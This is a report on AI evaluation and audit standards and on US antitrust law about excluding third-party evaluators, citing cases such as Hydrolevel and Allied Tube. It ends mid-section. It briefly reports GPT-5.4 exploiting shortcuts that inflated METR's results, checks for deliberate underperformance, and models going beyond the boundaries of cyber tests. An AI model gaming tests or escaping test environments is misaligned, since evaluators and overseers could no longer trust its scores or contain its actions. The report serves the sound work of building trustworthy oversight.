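# Who may take part in setting AI evaluation and audit standards, and whether excluding third-party evaluators is lawful

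## What evaluation and audit standards are, and what competition law asks about exclusion

AI developers, testing organizations and governments are writing common rules for testing AI systems for safety and for auditing the companies that build them. Third-party evaluators, which are organizations that test or audit an AI system or its developer and belong to neither the developer nor the customer, do much of that work. Some are nonprofits, such as METR. Others are companies, such as the cybersecurity firm Irregular, and a few are government institutes. Developers belong to many of the groups that write the rules, often alongside their competitors, and those groups' decisions can determine which evaluators get work. Competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) is relevant because it limits agreements among competitors, including agreements to exclude others.

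### What an evaluation standard settles

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could attack a company's network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a test for this, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into. UK AISI counts the steps a model completes as it uses more tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. To run such a test, an evaluator connects the model to a harness, the software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after a failure. The evaluator also limits how many tokens the model can use.

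Each of these choices affects the score, including the token budget. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. As an illustration, the institute describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. A regulator who set the danger threshold at 20% would approve that model at the smaller budget and block it at the larger one. A run at 50 million tokens costs only about $10 on average, though a reliable estimate takes many tasks and many repeats. The finding covers cyber tasks, and UK AISI leaves open whether it holds elsewhere.

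The harness matters as well. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tests when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the relevant parts available to the model. Scoring can matter more than either. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the raw results suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded the runs in which the model had exploited a shortcut.

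An evaluation standard is an agreed document on how to test an AI system and report the result. OpenAI wants such standards to require evaluators to state what claim the test supports, which tasks it contains, exactly which system they tested and with what safeguards, what budget they allowed, and how they drew out the model's best performance. Evaluators would also report their checks for cheating, leaked answers, refusals and deliberate underperformance. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published a draft that covers some of these topics. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the result, and lists third-party evaluators among its intended readers.

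### What an audit standard adds

An audit standard is an agreed document on how to check a developer's safety practices and who may do the checking. In the cyberattack example, the evaluator tests whether the model can break into the network. An auditor would check whether the company ran that test before release, whether its advertised safeguards exist, who could overrule the safety team, and how well the company protects the model from theft.

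*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what a full audit would involve for frontier AI, defined as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information such as model internals, governance records and staff interviews. The paper grades audits by four levels of assurance, the highest two of which are not yet feasible. At the lower levels auditors rely on what the company provides, and at the highest they could rule out material deception by the company.

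Much of the proposal concerns the auditors. They would disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving between industry and audit work, and standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. An audit standard therefore includes a rule about who is eligible to audit, which an evaluation standard can omit, at least in principle.

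Either kind of document can determine whether an evaluator's business succeeds. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, the firm Irregular worked with OpenAI and ran three suites of cyberattack tests. On one suite, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* advertises that OpenAI has cited the firm's evaluations in its system cards (the safety documents that a developer publishes with a model), and reports $80 million in funding and millions in annual revenue. If the main developers adopted a standard that prescribed a different kind of cyber test, Irregular's suites, however good, would presumably lose much of their commercial value.

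Nonprofit evaluators are less secure. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes their philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient, and Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to write audit requirements into public procurement, and they expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. If that happens, an auditor whose reports do not count for procurement or insurance will have few customers.

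### Three kinds of exclusion

Many standards come from a consortium, a group of organizations that writes standards under its own membership rules. The consortium can turn an evaluator away or admit it without a vote. The evaluator then learns of a harmful clause late and cannot block it. Developers rarely have this problem. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the company's places in an international standards committee on AI, a consortium led by NIST, the Frontier Model Forum (a body of AI developers) and several other groups. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write criteria for third parties to use when they check AI systems against standards. An evaluator without a seat may still be able to comment. NIST, for example, accepted comments on its draft from anyone by email.

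**Accreditation** is formal recognition that an evaluator is competent and independent enough for its results to count. An evaluator without it can run the same test and get the same result, but nobody has to accept that result. Accreditation schemes for frontier AI are at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues propose a program with tiered certifications, overseen by a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. The nonprofit's standards would need final government approval.

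**A standard can leave out an evaluator's method or tool.** Even a voting member in good standing may find that the agreed text prescribes a test it does not run. This is often innocent. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, left red-team testing (adversarial probing for weaknesses) and evaluations of AI agents out of the scope of its best-practice document, and pointed readers to other guides, including METR's. A red-teaming firm loses little from that, but it would lose a great deal from a standard that made someone else's method the only acceptable one.

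Methods get into standards because someone proposes them. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, recommended that NIST draw on practices described in the Forum's own reports for a planned standard on testing and evaluation. That is not improper, and the reports may well be the best material available, but an evaluator with a rival method has reason to want to take part in drafting the standard.

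### Who competes with whom

Developers compete for customers. They can lose a sale over a bad safety result, and a good audit may help them win a government contract. Evaluators also compete, for contracts, grants, scarce specialists and access to unreleased models, so a consortium run entirely by evaluators could have its own reasons to keep a newcomer out.

A developer is usually the evaluator's customer, or at least the party that grants access, but it can also be a rival. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose security-testing tools were trusted by more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies, by OpenAI's count. OpenAI planned to build the technology into its own platform for business customers and to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source version. An independent firm that sells testing software to the same businesses would then compete with a company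 that also makes the models being tested and gives away some of its testing tools. If that developer votes on whether a standard should recognize the independent firm's tool, it votes as both a customer and a competitor.

### Good reasons and bad ones

Most refusals probably have ordinary reasons. The evaluator may lack competence. The Frontier Model Forum observes that external evaluators' methods vary in quality and that few experts combine skill in AI testing with knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. The evaluator may also have a conflict of interest, for example because one developer supplies most of its income. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Finally, the committee may need to limit its size, since one that seats every interested organization may never finish a document.

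Security and confidentiality deserve particular weight in AI because evaluators may handle trade secrets and unreleased models with some protections switched off. The Frontier Model Forum holds that evaluators should show they can protect such access before they get it. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests at UK AISI and Irregular, in Irregular's case because of a misconfigured test environment. Both are among the best-known evaluators, so a body would have a strong case for requiring every evaluator to prove that its facilities are secure.

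Members of a standards body may have suspect motives for excluding an evaluator, such as avoiding embarrassing results or protecting a member's own testing product. A developer can act on the first motive without a consortium, since Brundage and colleagues report that developers can already substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Members are unlikely to record either motive, but outsiders can check whether the body published its criterion beforehand, applied it to its own members and asked for no more than the stated purpose required. A security rule that binds outside evaluators but exempts a member's testing subsidiary would raise suspicion. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, recommends that professional associations in AI assurance publish their membership criteria, vet applicants and set up clear complaints processes,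 which would make such checks easier.

### The elements of a Section 1 claim

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US rule on joint exclusion, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade" (quoted in Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Read literally, that would outlaw most commerce, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. For example, three large developers might agree, through a consortium, to accept cyber evaluations only from accredited firms. If the consortium denied accreditation to a testing company, the company could sue under Section 1.

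The company must first prove an agreement, because Section 1 covers joint conduct. This is fairly easy if competing developers adopted a rule together. ProMarket similarly describes Project Glasswing, an alliance of technology companies on AI security, as clearly concerted action. Proving an agreement is harder if there is no common rule and each developer stopped hiring the company. They may all have read the same report of a security lapse and separately decided to stop, which is lawful. The company would need evidence, such as messages or votes, that they decided together.

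Next, the court chooses how to judge the agreement. Under the per se rule, some agreements, such as price fixing and the division of markets between competitors, are unlawful without proof of their effect on the market. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition. The choice of rule often decides the case, because proving market effects is slow and expensive, and a plaintiff under the per se rule does not have to do it.

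The testing company would call its exclusion a group boycott, an agreement among firms to refuse to deal with another firm. Some group boycotts fall under the per se rule, but in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) the U.S. Supreme Court declined to apply that rule automatically when a purchasing cooperative expelled a member. The Court required the plaintiff to show first that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for effective competition. A consortium with a plausible safety reason for its accreditation rule can therefore expect courts to apply the rule of reason in most cases. A federal statute guarantees that treatment to standards development organizations that follow certain open procedures.

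The rule of reason depends largely on market power, which is the ability to raise prices, lower quality or exclude rivals without losing business to others. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018) describes the inquiry as a fact-specific assessment of market power and market structure. Measuring market power requires defining the market, and the parties will dispute the definition. Three large developers may account for most of the demand if the market is cyber evaluation of frontier models, but they are minor customers if it is software security testing in general, where the excluded company has plenty of other work.

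The American Express case shows how market definition can decide the outcome. The company had barred merchants from steering customers toward other cards. The appeals court held that credit cards form one market, with merchants on one side and cardholders on the other, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed. The plaintiffs lost because their evidence of higher merchant fees covered only one side of that market. The restraint in that case was in contracts between a company and its customers. When competitors make an agreement with one another, courts have sometimes accepted a less exact market definition.

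The burden of proof then moves back and forth:

1. The plaintiff must show that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market. Higher prices, reduced output or lower quality will do as direct proof; market power together with some evidence of harm can serve as indirect proof.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants must show a reason for the restraint that favors competition. The three developers might argue that customers trust evaluations more when every evaluator meets a security standard.
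3. The plaintiff can answer that less restrictive means would achieve the same benefit, for example testing on the developer's own premises under supervision.

For AI evaluation, the hard part may be deciding who counts as "consumers" in the first step. The developers buy the tests directly, but they also did the excluding and are presumably content with it. The testing company's stronger argument is that exclusion lowers the quality of safety information and so harms the businesses, insurers and agencies that rely on it. This harm is real but difficult to measure.

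A private plaintiff must also prove antitrust injury, which means its harm must result from reduced competition and not merely from losing business. The requirement comes from *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), in which bowling alleys complained that a large company had bought failing competing alleys and kept them open. The Supreme Court refused them damages because they had lost the customers they would have gained from the closures to continued competition. An evaluator that loses a contract because a rival built a better cyber test is in the same position. If it lost the contract because the rival's customers and owners agreed to disqualify it, and buyers now have less choice or worse tests, it may have a claim. A successful private plaintiff can normally recover three times its actual loss.

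Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies, and decisions by their associations, that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It exempts agreements whose benefits meet certain conditions.

None of this obliges a developer to hire any particular evaluator. A firm acting alone is usually free to choose its evaluators, even for poor reasons, because it has made no agreement with other firms. The main exception is a firm with monopoly power, to which Section 2 of the Sherman Act applies. OpenAI, for instance, asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, reasoning that users are likely to work through the same interface. OpenAI is setting this condition as a customer and only for its own models, so an evaluator who dislikes it can look for other customers.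 If all the large developers agreed to require Codex for every model, a maker of rival testing software could point to an agreement, and a court would have to consider the remaining elements of the claim.

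## Four US Supreme Court cases on refused approval, packed votes and lost membership

Between 1961 and 1988 the Supreme Court decided four cases that a lawyer for an excluded evaluator would probably read first. The plaintiffs made gas heaters, boiler parts and plastic pipe, or sold stationery, so the cases fit AI evaluation imperfectly. But the groups they dealt with tested products, interpreted a code, admitted members and held votes, and an AI consortium will do much the same.

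### Radiant Burners: the refused seal

The plaintiff in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Co* (1961) made gas heaters. A trade association tested burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. It refused the seal to Radiant's, and Radiant sued the association and ten of its members, including pipeline companies, gas distributors and rival burner manufacturers. According to the complaint, the tests were not objective because some of Radiant's competitors influenced them. Two of the gas distributors also refused to supply gas for Radiant's burners, which effectively shut the company out of the market.

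The trial court dismissed the complaint. The Supreme Court held that the dismissal was wrong, citing *Klor's* (1959), an earlier boycott case about a store that lost its wholesale supplies. The ruling established only that Radiant's allegations, if true, would amount to a violation, and Radiant had not yet proved that anyone rigged a test.

An evaluator that applies for accreditation is in Radiant's position, because it is being tested and some of the people who set or run the test may be its rivals. The refusal of gas matters because it makes a heater useless, whereas the lack of a seal only makes it hard to sell. For an evaluator, the equivalent of gas is access to models. If a consortium refuses accreditation but every developer remains free to hire the evaluator, the evaluator has perhaps half of Radiant's case. If the developers also agree to open their models only to accredited firms,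 it has close to all of it.

Radiant could also point to direct competitors among the defendants. An evaluator could do the same if the accreditation committee included a rival evaluator or a developer with its own testing product. This would be harder if the committee were made up of developers that only buy tests.

### Hydrolevel: the competitor on the committee

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was a nonprofit with over 90,000 members and more than 400 codes and standards. Volunteers from industry and government did most of the writing. The codes were advisory, but 46 states had adopted its boiler code, which required every heating boiler to have a low-water fuel cutoff. The cutoff stops the fuel when the water drops too low. Without one, a boiler can run dry and explode.

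Justice Blackmun (1982), in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp*, described how a manufacturer used that code against a rival. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for cutoffs for decades. Hydrolevel entered it in the mid-1960s with a different design, a fixed probe in the side of the boiler. Boiler water surges and bubbles, so its level can seem to dip below the probe even when there is plenty of water. Hydrolevel therefore added a short time delay to prevent needless shutdowns. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought from M&M for several years, switched to Hydrolevel.

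An M&M vice president, John James, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for an insurance company whose controlling shareholder would buy M&M within the year. James and Hardin drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a no. The letter was sent under the name of another M&M vice president. ASME's staff routinely passed such letters to the subcommittee chairman, so Hardin replied to the letter he had helped draft. He treated the reply as "unofficial", so he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and mailed it on ASME stationery.

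Hardin wrote that a time delay left no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This was wrong, because an installer can place the cutoff high enough to allow for the delay. M&M's salesmen nonetheless told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

Hydrolevel found out several months later, from a former customer, and demanded a correction. By the time the subcommittee took up the complaint, James was its chairman. ASME replied in June 1972 that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it confirmed the intent of the earlier answer and added a warning paragraph that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about the affair in 1974, ASME investigated, failed to discover James's part in the letter, and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. James's part came out when he testified before a Senate subcommittee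 in 1975. Hydrolevel sued within months, and before trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

M&M and Hardin's employer settled, which left ASME as the only defendant. ASME argued that it should be liable only if it had approved what James and Hardin did, or if they had meant to benefit the society. Hardly anyone at ASME had known about the scheme, and the benefit went to M&M.

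The Court rejected both conditions and applied apparent authority, a rule from agency law. Under this rule, an organization is liable for what its representative does if it has put him in a position where outsiders reasonably believe he speaks for it. The reply hurt Hydrolevel because it seemed to come from ASME, which customers trusted on boiler safety. Blackmun also gave two practical reasons: a standards body liable only for what it approved would have an incentive to know as little as possible about its committees, and only the body can supervise all of them systematically. ASME did start to publish its written interpretations after the affair, and it corrected some of them on review.

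The trial court had entered a judgment of $7.5 million against ASME. The appeals court found the damages excessive and ordered a new calculation, and the Supreme Court did not consider the amount. M&M had settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. Justice Powell, who dissented with two others, thought it perverse that the nonprofit might pay about ten times as much as the companies behind the fraud. He also pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, could not police every answer, and might stop answering.

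Powell's worry applies with some force to an AI consortium with a small staff. Still, having someone with no stake in the answer read it would have stopped Hardin and taken little effort. Chief Justice Burger agreed that ASME was liable, but because the jury had found that ASME ratified the conduct, so five justices supported the rule on apparent authority.

For an evaluator, *Hydrolevel* matters most after a standard is finished. A consortium will get questions about what its standard means, and a developer's employee may answer them. If that employee writes on the consortium's letterhead that a rival evaluator's test harness does not conform, the evaluator can sue the consortium as well as the developer, even if nobody else at the consortium knew about the motive. The evaluator would still have to prove that the reply was part of an anticompetitive scheme. The Court noted that the case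 did not involve a good-faith interpretation with reasonable support in health or safety, so it left open whether safety could be a defense.

### Northwest Wholesale Stationers: the expelled member

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers, Inc. v. Pacific Stationery & Printing Co* (Justice Brennan, 1985) concerned the expulsion of Pacific, which had been a member of Northwest for 20 years. Northwest, a buying cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers, charged members and outsiders the same price, but members got a rebate from its profits at the end of the year. In 1974 the cooperative barred members from selling both wholesale and retail, but exempted Pacific, which did both. Pacific changed hands in 1977, and the new owners did not officially report the sale, apparently in breach of a bylaw. In 1978 the members voted Pacific out without notice, a hearing or an explanation. Northwest later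 gave the unreported sale as the reason, but Pacific suspected that the real reason was its wholesale business.

The appeals court found a per se violation because there had been no hearing. It relied on *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), in which the exchange had ordered its members to remove their direct telephone lines to an outside broker and refused to tell him why. Brennan explained that *Silver* depended on a securities statute. Congress had allowed the exchange to regulate itself, which exempted it from antitrust law, but only as long as it acted fairly. The cooperative had no such exemption. In an ordinary case, then, the fairness of the procedure does not affect whether an expulsion is unlawful, per se or otherwise.

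Antitrust law therefore does not entitle an evaluator to a hearing, which weakens the case of one whose main complaint is that nobody listened to it. If a consortium's own bylaws promise a hearing, the evaluator may be able to enforce that promise.

Brennan then asked when the loss of membership is so likely to harm competition that a court can condemn it per se. He reviewed boycotts the Court had condemned, including *Radiant Burners*, which he described as the denial of a necessary certification. In most of those cases, a group of firms had tried to put competitors at a disadvantage by cutting them off from suppliers or customers they needed. Often the group dominated the market and the victim could not compete without what it had lost. The groups generally had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market work better. A boycott need not have all these traits to fall under the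 per se rule.

Brennan considered a buying cooperative different because it usually helps small retailers cut costs and needs some rules to function. An expelled member therefore has to show that the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something essential before the per se rule applies, and Pacific had not done so. According to the record, Pacific received about $10,000 in rebates in its last year of membership, and its annual sales of $7.6 million were larger than the cooperative's. The participating justices unanimously sent the case back for the appeals court to review the trial court's finding that the expulsion had not harmed competition.

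A court would probably require a similar showing if a standards consortium expelled an evaluator. An evaluator that loses its place in one of several consortia but can still get work is in a position like Pacific's. The per se rule could apply if a single consortium controls something that evaluators cannot do without, such as the only accreditation that the large developers accept. Even then, Brennan's examples mostly involved firms that hurt their own competitors, and developers that only buy tests would not be competing with the evaluators.

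Brennan allowed in his footnotes that a group that still deals with an outsider, but on worse terms, might fall under the per se rule if it puts a competing firm at a severe disadvantage. A consortium could do this by giving members an evaluation protocol months before anyone else. He also found Pacific's suspicion of retaliation troubling, if true. If an expulsion has no substantial relation to the purposes that justify the group, a court may infer a wish to harm competition, though it would do so under the rule of reason. A consortium may therefore decline to give reasons, but it risks having to supply one later in court.

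### Allied Tube: the packed meeting

Carlon, a division of Indian Head, made flexible plastic conduit, tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors and cost less to install than steel conduit. Builders cared whether the National Electrical Code permitted it, since many state and local governments adopt that code as law. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body with over 31,500 individual and group members, revised the code every three years. A panel of experts considered each proposal first, and no single interest could hold more than a third of a panel's seats. The full membership then voted at an annual meeting, where no such cap applied.

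The panel approved plastic conduit in December 1979. Judge Lumbard (1987) recounted in *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* that Allied, the largest US producer of steel conduit, then agreed with other steel companies to bring as many voters as possible to the meeting in Boston in May 1980. Allied itself enrolled 155 people, including employees, sales agents and the wife of its national sales director, and spent over $100,000 on their fees and expenses. With the other companies' recruits, the steel side had 230 votes. Allied gave its people a seating chart and boxed lunches. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told them how to vote. Few had the technical documents needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke against the proposal.

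The meeting voted 394 to 390 to send plastic conduit back to the panel, which kept it out of the 1981 code. Without four of the recruits, the vote would have been a tie. Carlon appealed within the association, whose board found that Allied had circumvented the rules without violating them.

A jury found that Allied had subverted the association's process and unreasonably restrained trade. It put Carlon's lost profits at $3.8 million, which was automatically tripled to $11.4 million in damages. The trial judge set the verdict aside on the ground that Allied had in effect been lobbying the government, but the appeals court reinstated it. The Supreme Court affirmed the appeals court's decision 7 to 2 on June 13, 1988, according to Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*.

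The trial judge had relied on the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court decisions of the 1960s. Under it, companies may jointly ask the government for laws that hurt their competitors, because the First Amendment protects the right to petition. Allied argued that its votes were a petition too. It said that governments copied the code so routinely that the NFPA was practically a legislature, and that anyone who wanted to influence the law had to influence the code first.

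Lumbard gave several reasons why this failed. Unlike a legislature, which answers to voters, a private association answers to nobody outside it, and its members may be there to serve their employers. A court would also struggle to say how many governments must adopt a code, and with how few changes, before its authors count as lawmakers. Allied could also have lobbied states and cities directly, since its own survey showed that over half of those polled had amended the code before adopting it or had not adopted it at all.

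The kind of harm also mattered. Carlon sought damages only for the stigma of being left out of the code, which Allied had advertised to customers and which lost Carlon sales even where plastic conduit was legal. It did not seek damages for sales lost because a government had banned its product. According to the summary in LexPlug's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, the Supreme Court held that there is no immunity when the harm flows directly from the private action, even if governments widely adopt the association's standards.

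This limits what an evaluator could recover. If developers pack a vote on an AI evaluation standard and a state then writes the standard into law, the evaluator could seek damages for private customers who stopped hiring it because of the standard. It would be much harder to claim for business it lost because the statute required another method. Developers who ask the legislature directly for the same rule keep their immunity, even if the request is self-serving.

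Allied had better arguments than its tactics suggest. Burning plastic conduit can give off toxic fumes, and the trial judge told the jury that there was a scientific basis for concern. Allied also warned that the threat of triple damages would drive industry members, who often pay for safety research, out of standards work. Lumbard answered that Allied had filled a room with paid voters who had little ability or inclination to judge the question for themselves, and that literal compliance with the rules did not excuse this. He also refused to treat the scientific case for the exclusion as a defense. That refusal is hard to reconcile with *Hydrolevel*, where the Supreme Court took care to leave good-faith safety interpretations out of its ruling. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Allied Tube* concerned immunity and did not address that defense.

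Carlon had members at the Boston meeting and the support of the expert panel, but it lost, partly because it thought until mid-April that the rules did not allow a motion to send the proposal back. By then it was too late to enroll new voters, who had to join at least 30 days before the meeting. The NFPA changed its rules afterward. An evaluator with a vote in an AI consortium should therefore care about how easily other members can add votes. A limit on each interest's share does little good if it covers the technical committee but not the final ballot, or if a developer can enroll its subsidiaries and contractors separately.

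None of the four plaintiffs had asked for the right to vote in a standards body and been refused. Lawyers for a third-party evaluator in that position would have to argue by analogy, most likely from Pacific's lost membership or from the way Allied packed the vote.

### The Justice Department's filings of 2025

In a lawsuit between private parties, the Justice Department can file a statement of interest to tell the court how it reads the law. The judge does not have to follow the statement, but it shows how the government might approach a case of its own.

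The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (July 2025) concerns the Trusted News Initiative, a partnership of news organizations and internet platforms. A group of online publishers sued the *Washington Post*, the BBC, the Associated Press and Reuters, alleging that the partnership had kept them off the large platforms because their reporting on COVID-19 and US politics contradicted its members' reporting. The defendants replied that, at most, they had decided together what counted as misinformation and flagged examples, and that each platform then made its own decisions. The department took no position on the disputed facts.

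The arrangement is similar to one that AI developers might adopt, in which competitors agree on criteria for what is reliable and outsiders who fail the criteria lose access to customers. The department says the rule of reason generally applies if competitors agree only on what a standard contains, or share information about quality. If they also agree on how they will act on the standard, it says a court should be more suspicious. It cites a footnote in *Allied Tube* for the point that joint efforts to enforce a private standard face more rigorous scrutiny than an agreement on its text. It adds that a nominally voluntary standard can be mandatory in practice, as the codes in *Hydrolevel* were.

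Where competitors have plainly agreed to withhold something customers want, the department would let a court skip the detailed market analysis and require the defendants to justify themselves. Its examples include a group of dentists who agreed not to send X-rays to insurance companies, and *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), which may be the closest precedent for a refused membership. The news agency's bylaws prohibited members from selling news to nonmembers and gave each member powers to block its own competitors from joining. The Supreme Court held the arrangement unlawful. A consortium that let each evaluator veto rival evaluators, and gave useful test data only to members, would have worryingly similar rules.

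On this reading, a dozen developers could publish shared criteria for a credible cyberattack test and expect a court to weigh the benefits against the harm. They would face more legal risk if they also agreed to reject results from any evaluator that did not meet the criteria. Replacing that agreement with a shared list of unreliable evaluators, and leaving each developer to decide for itself, might not reduce the risk much. The department argues that even joint flagging can be reviewed under the rule of reason when a plaintiff adequately alleges harm to competition.

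The filing would also help an evaluator show that the harm from its exclusion counts under antitrust law. The department argues that competition covers the quality and diversity of information where consumers value them, and that a company may have suffered antitrust injury if it loses revenue because it can no longer reach those consumers. An evaluator could therefore argue that its exclusion harms buyers who rely on test results, but it would need evidence that those buyers value quality and diversity in the results.

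The department overstates the cases in one place, where it cites *Allied Tube* and *Hydrolevel* for the statement that the Supreme Court has found violations where competitors tried to exclude rivals from the standard-setting process. In both cases a jury had found the violation, and the Supreme Court decided only whether Allied had immunity and whether ASME was liable for its volunteers' actions. Carlon had taken part in the process from the start, and Hydrolevel complained about a false reading of the code, so neither case was about exclusion from the process.

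Seventeen days earlier, the department and the US patent office had filed the *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) in a patent case. Radian Memory Systems, a small company with patents on data storage, accused Samsung of infringement. Radian says that Samsung and other members of NVM Express, a private consortium, pressed it to join while they were developing storage standards. Radian refused because members had to license their patented technology to one another for free, and it says the members then used its technology anyway.

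Radian did not bring an antitrust claim, but the department raised the issue itself. It warned that the usual concerns about standards bodies are "particularly acute" when large implementers with market power control them. Implementers build products to the standard and are customers for the technology in it. Large buyers that act together can have monopsony power, which lets them dictate terms to a supplier who has nowhere else to sell. Frontier developers are in much the same position toward evaluators. If they controlled a consortium, they could use its rules to set the price of a test or the conditions under which an evaluator may publish.

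In a footnote to the filing, the department noted that NVM Express is a private consortium, not a formal standards development organization. For purposes of the brief, it analyzed the two kinds of group in the same way because their members collaborate in similar ways. An AI consortium therefore cannot count on its informality to escape the warning. The department had already commented on standard-setting in 2019, in a suit that a testing company brought over a testing standard.

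The warning is only a few sentences in a brief about patent injunctions, and no court has adopted it in that case. RPX's *Motion Drawing US Government’s Interest in Expanding Access to Injunctive Relief* (2025) reported that by July 14 the motion that had prompted the brief was no longer pending.

In another 2025 filing, in *Disney v. InterDigital*, the department argued that a patent essential to a standard does not automatically give its owner market power, and that conduct is anticompetitive only if it harms the competitive process, according to the patent news site ip fray. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) attached that filing to a new one in April in a dispute between Samsung and the memory company Netlist. By the same logic, an evaluator whose competitor's method ends up in a standard would still have to prove that customers follow the standard when they choose whom to hire.

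## NSS Labs v. Symantec: a testing company sues over a testing standard

In September 2018 NSS Labs, a company that tested security software, sued several vendors whose products it tested, along with the standards group they all belonged to. The case is the closest decided one to the complaint an AI evaluator might bring. NSS Labs was a third-party evaluator. The vendors it sued could hire it or be criticized in its reports, much as AI developers can with their evaluators, and security vendors held most of the votes in the group that wrote the testing standard. NSS Labs lost the only ruling on its claims, largely because of gaps in its complaint, and later dropped the suit.

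### The testing company and the standards group

NSS Labs, of Austin, Texas, tested endpoint protection software, which guards laptops, phones and similar devices against attack. *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2019) describes two kinds of test that the company sold. For a public test, it compared several competing products and sold the report to users, potential users and the vendors. For a private test, it examined one product under a non-disclosure agreement with the vendor. The company rated products as Recommended, Neutral or Caution, and did not charge vendors to take part in its group tests (NSS Labs, 2019).

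Vendors who paid for private tests could therefore get a bad grade in public. CrowdStrike said its private testing gave it no confidence in NSS Labs, and it declined to join a public test. On February 10, 2017, it sued NSS Labs in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware (*CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*). It sought an order to keep NSS Labs from using CrowdStrike's software in any public test or publishing anything about it. The suit did not stop publication, according to SecurityWeek's *Testing Firm NSS Labs Declares War on Antivirus Industry*.

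Vendors and testing companies founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a California nonprofit, in 2008. According to SecurityWeek, it was needed because each lab tested in its own way, nobody certified the labs, and a biased or badly flawed method could go unnoticed. In 2018 AMTSO had 51 members, including Microsoft, McAfee, Symantec, CrowdStrike and NSS Labs. An NSS Labs employee sat on the working group that developed the standard. Vendors outnumbered testers by about three to one, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Gets Involved in Antitrust Case Against Symantec and Others* (2019). AMTSO did not dispute that it had more vendors than testers, but said the ratio reflected the market and that anyone could join.

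### What the 2018 standard required

AMTSO's members voted to adopt the standard in May 2018. It let testers choose their own methods but required them to disclose their test plans to vendors before testing. Edwards, Dumitrascu and colleagues (2018) produced one such plan, *Q4 2018 Endpoint Protection Test Plan*, with AMTSO for the testing firm SE Labs. It covered products for large companies, small businesses and consumers. They completed the first version in September and revised it twice by late November.

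NSS Labs thought this defeated the purpose of independent testing, because a vendor that knew the plan could tune its product to the threats in the test. Buyers would then see a good score and assume the product was equally good against other threats. AMTSO argued in the foreword to the standard that tests are more likely to be fair when tester and vendor communicate about the product and the method. It added that opaque or unfair tests cost vendors money and distract them from serious threats.

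Both arguments have some merit, and their strength depends largely on how detailed the plan is. A plan that names the kinds of attack reveals far less than one that lists the malware samples. The same problem arises with AI. A developer that knows the tasks in a cyber test can train its model on them, but an evaluator that gives no notice may use the wrong settings and underestimate the model's capabilities.

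NSS Labs said that vendors easily outvoted testers when AMTSO adopted the standard. One vendor, ESET, voted against it, however. MSSP Alert's *NSS Labs Sues CrowdStrike, ESET, Symantec Claiming Security Testing Conspiracy* reported that three other testers, AV-Comparatives, AV-Test and SKD Labs, had also pushed back.

### The complaint of September 2018

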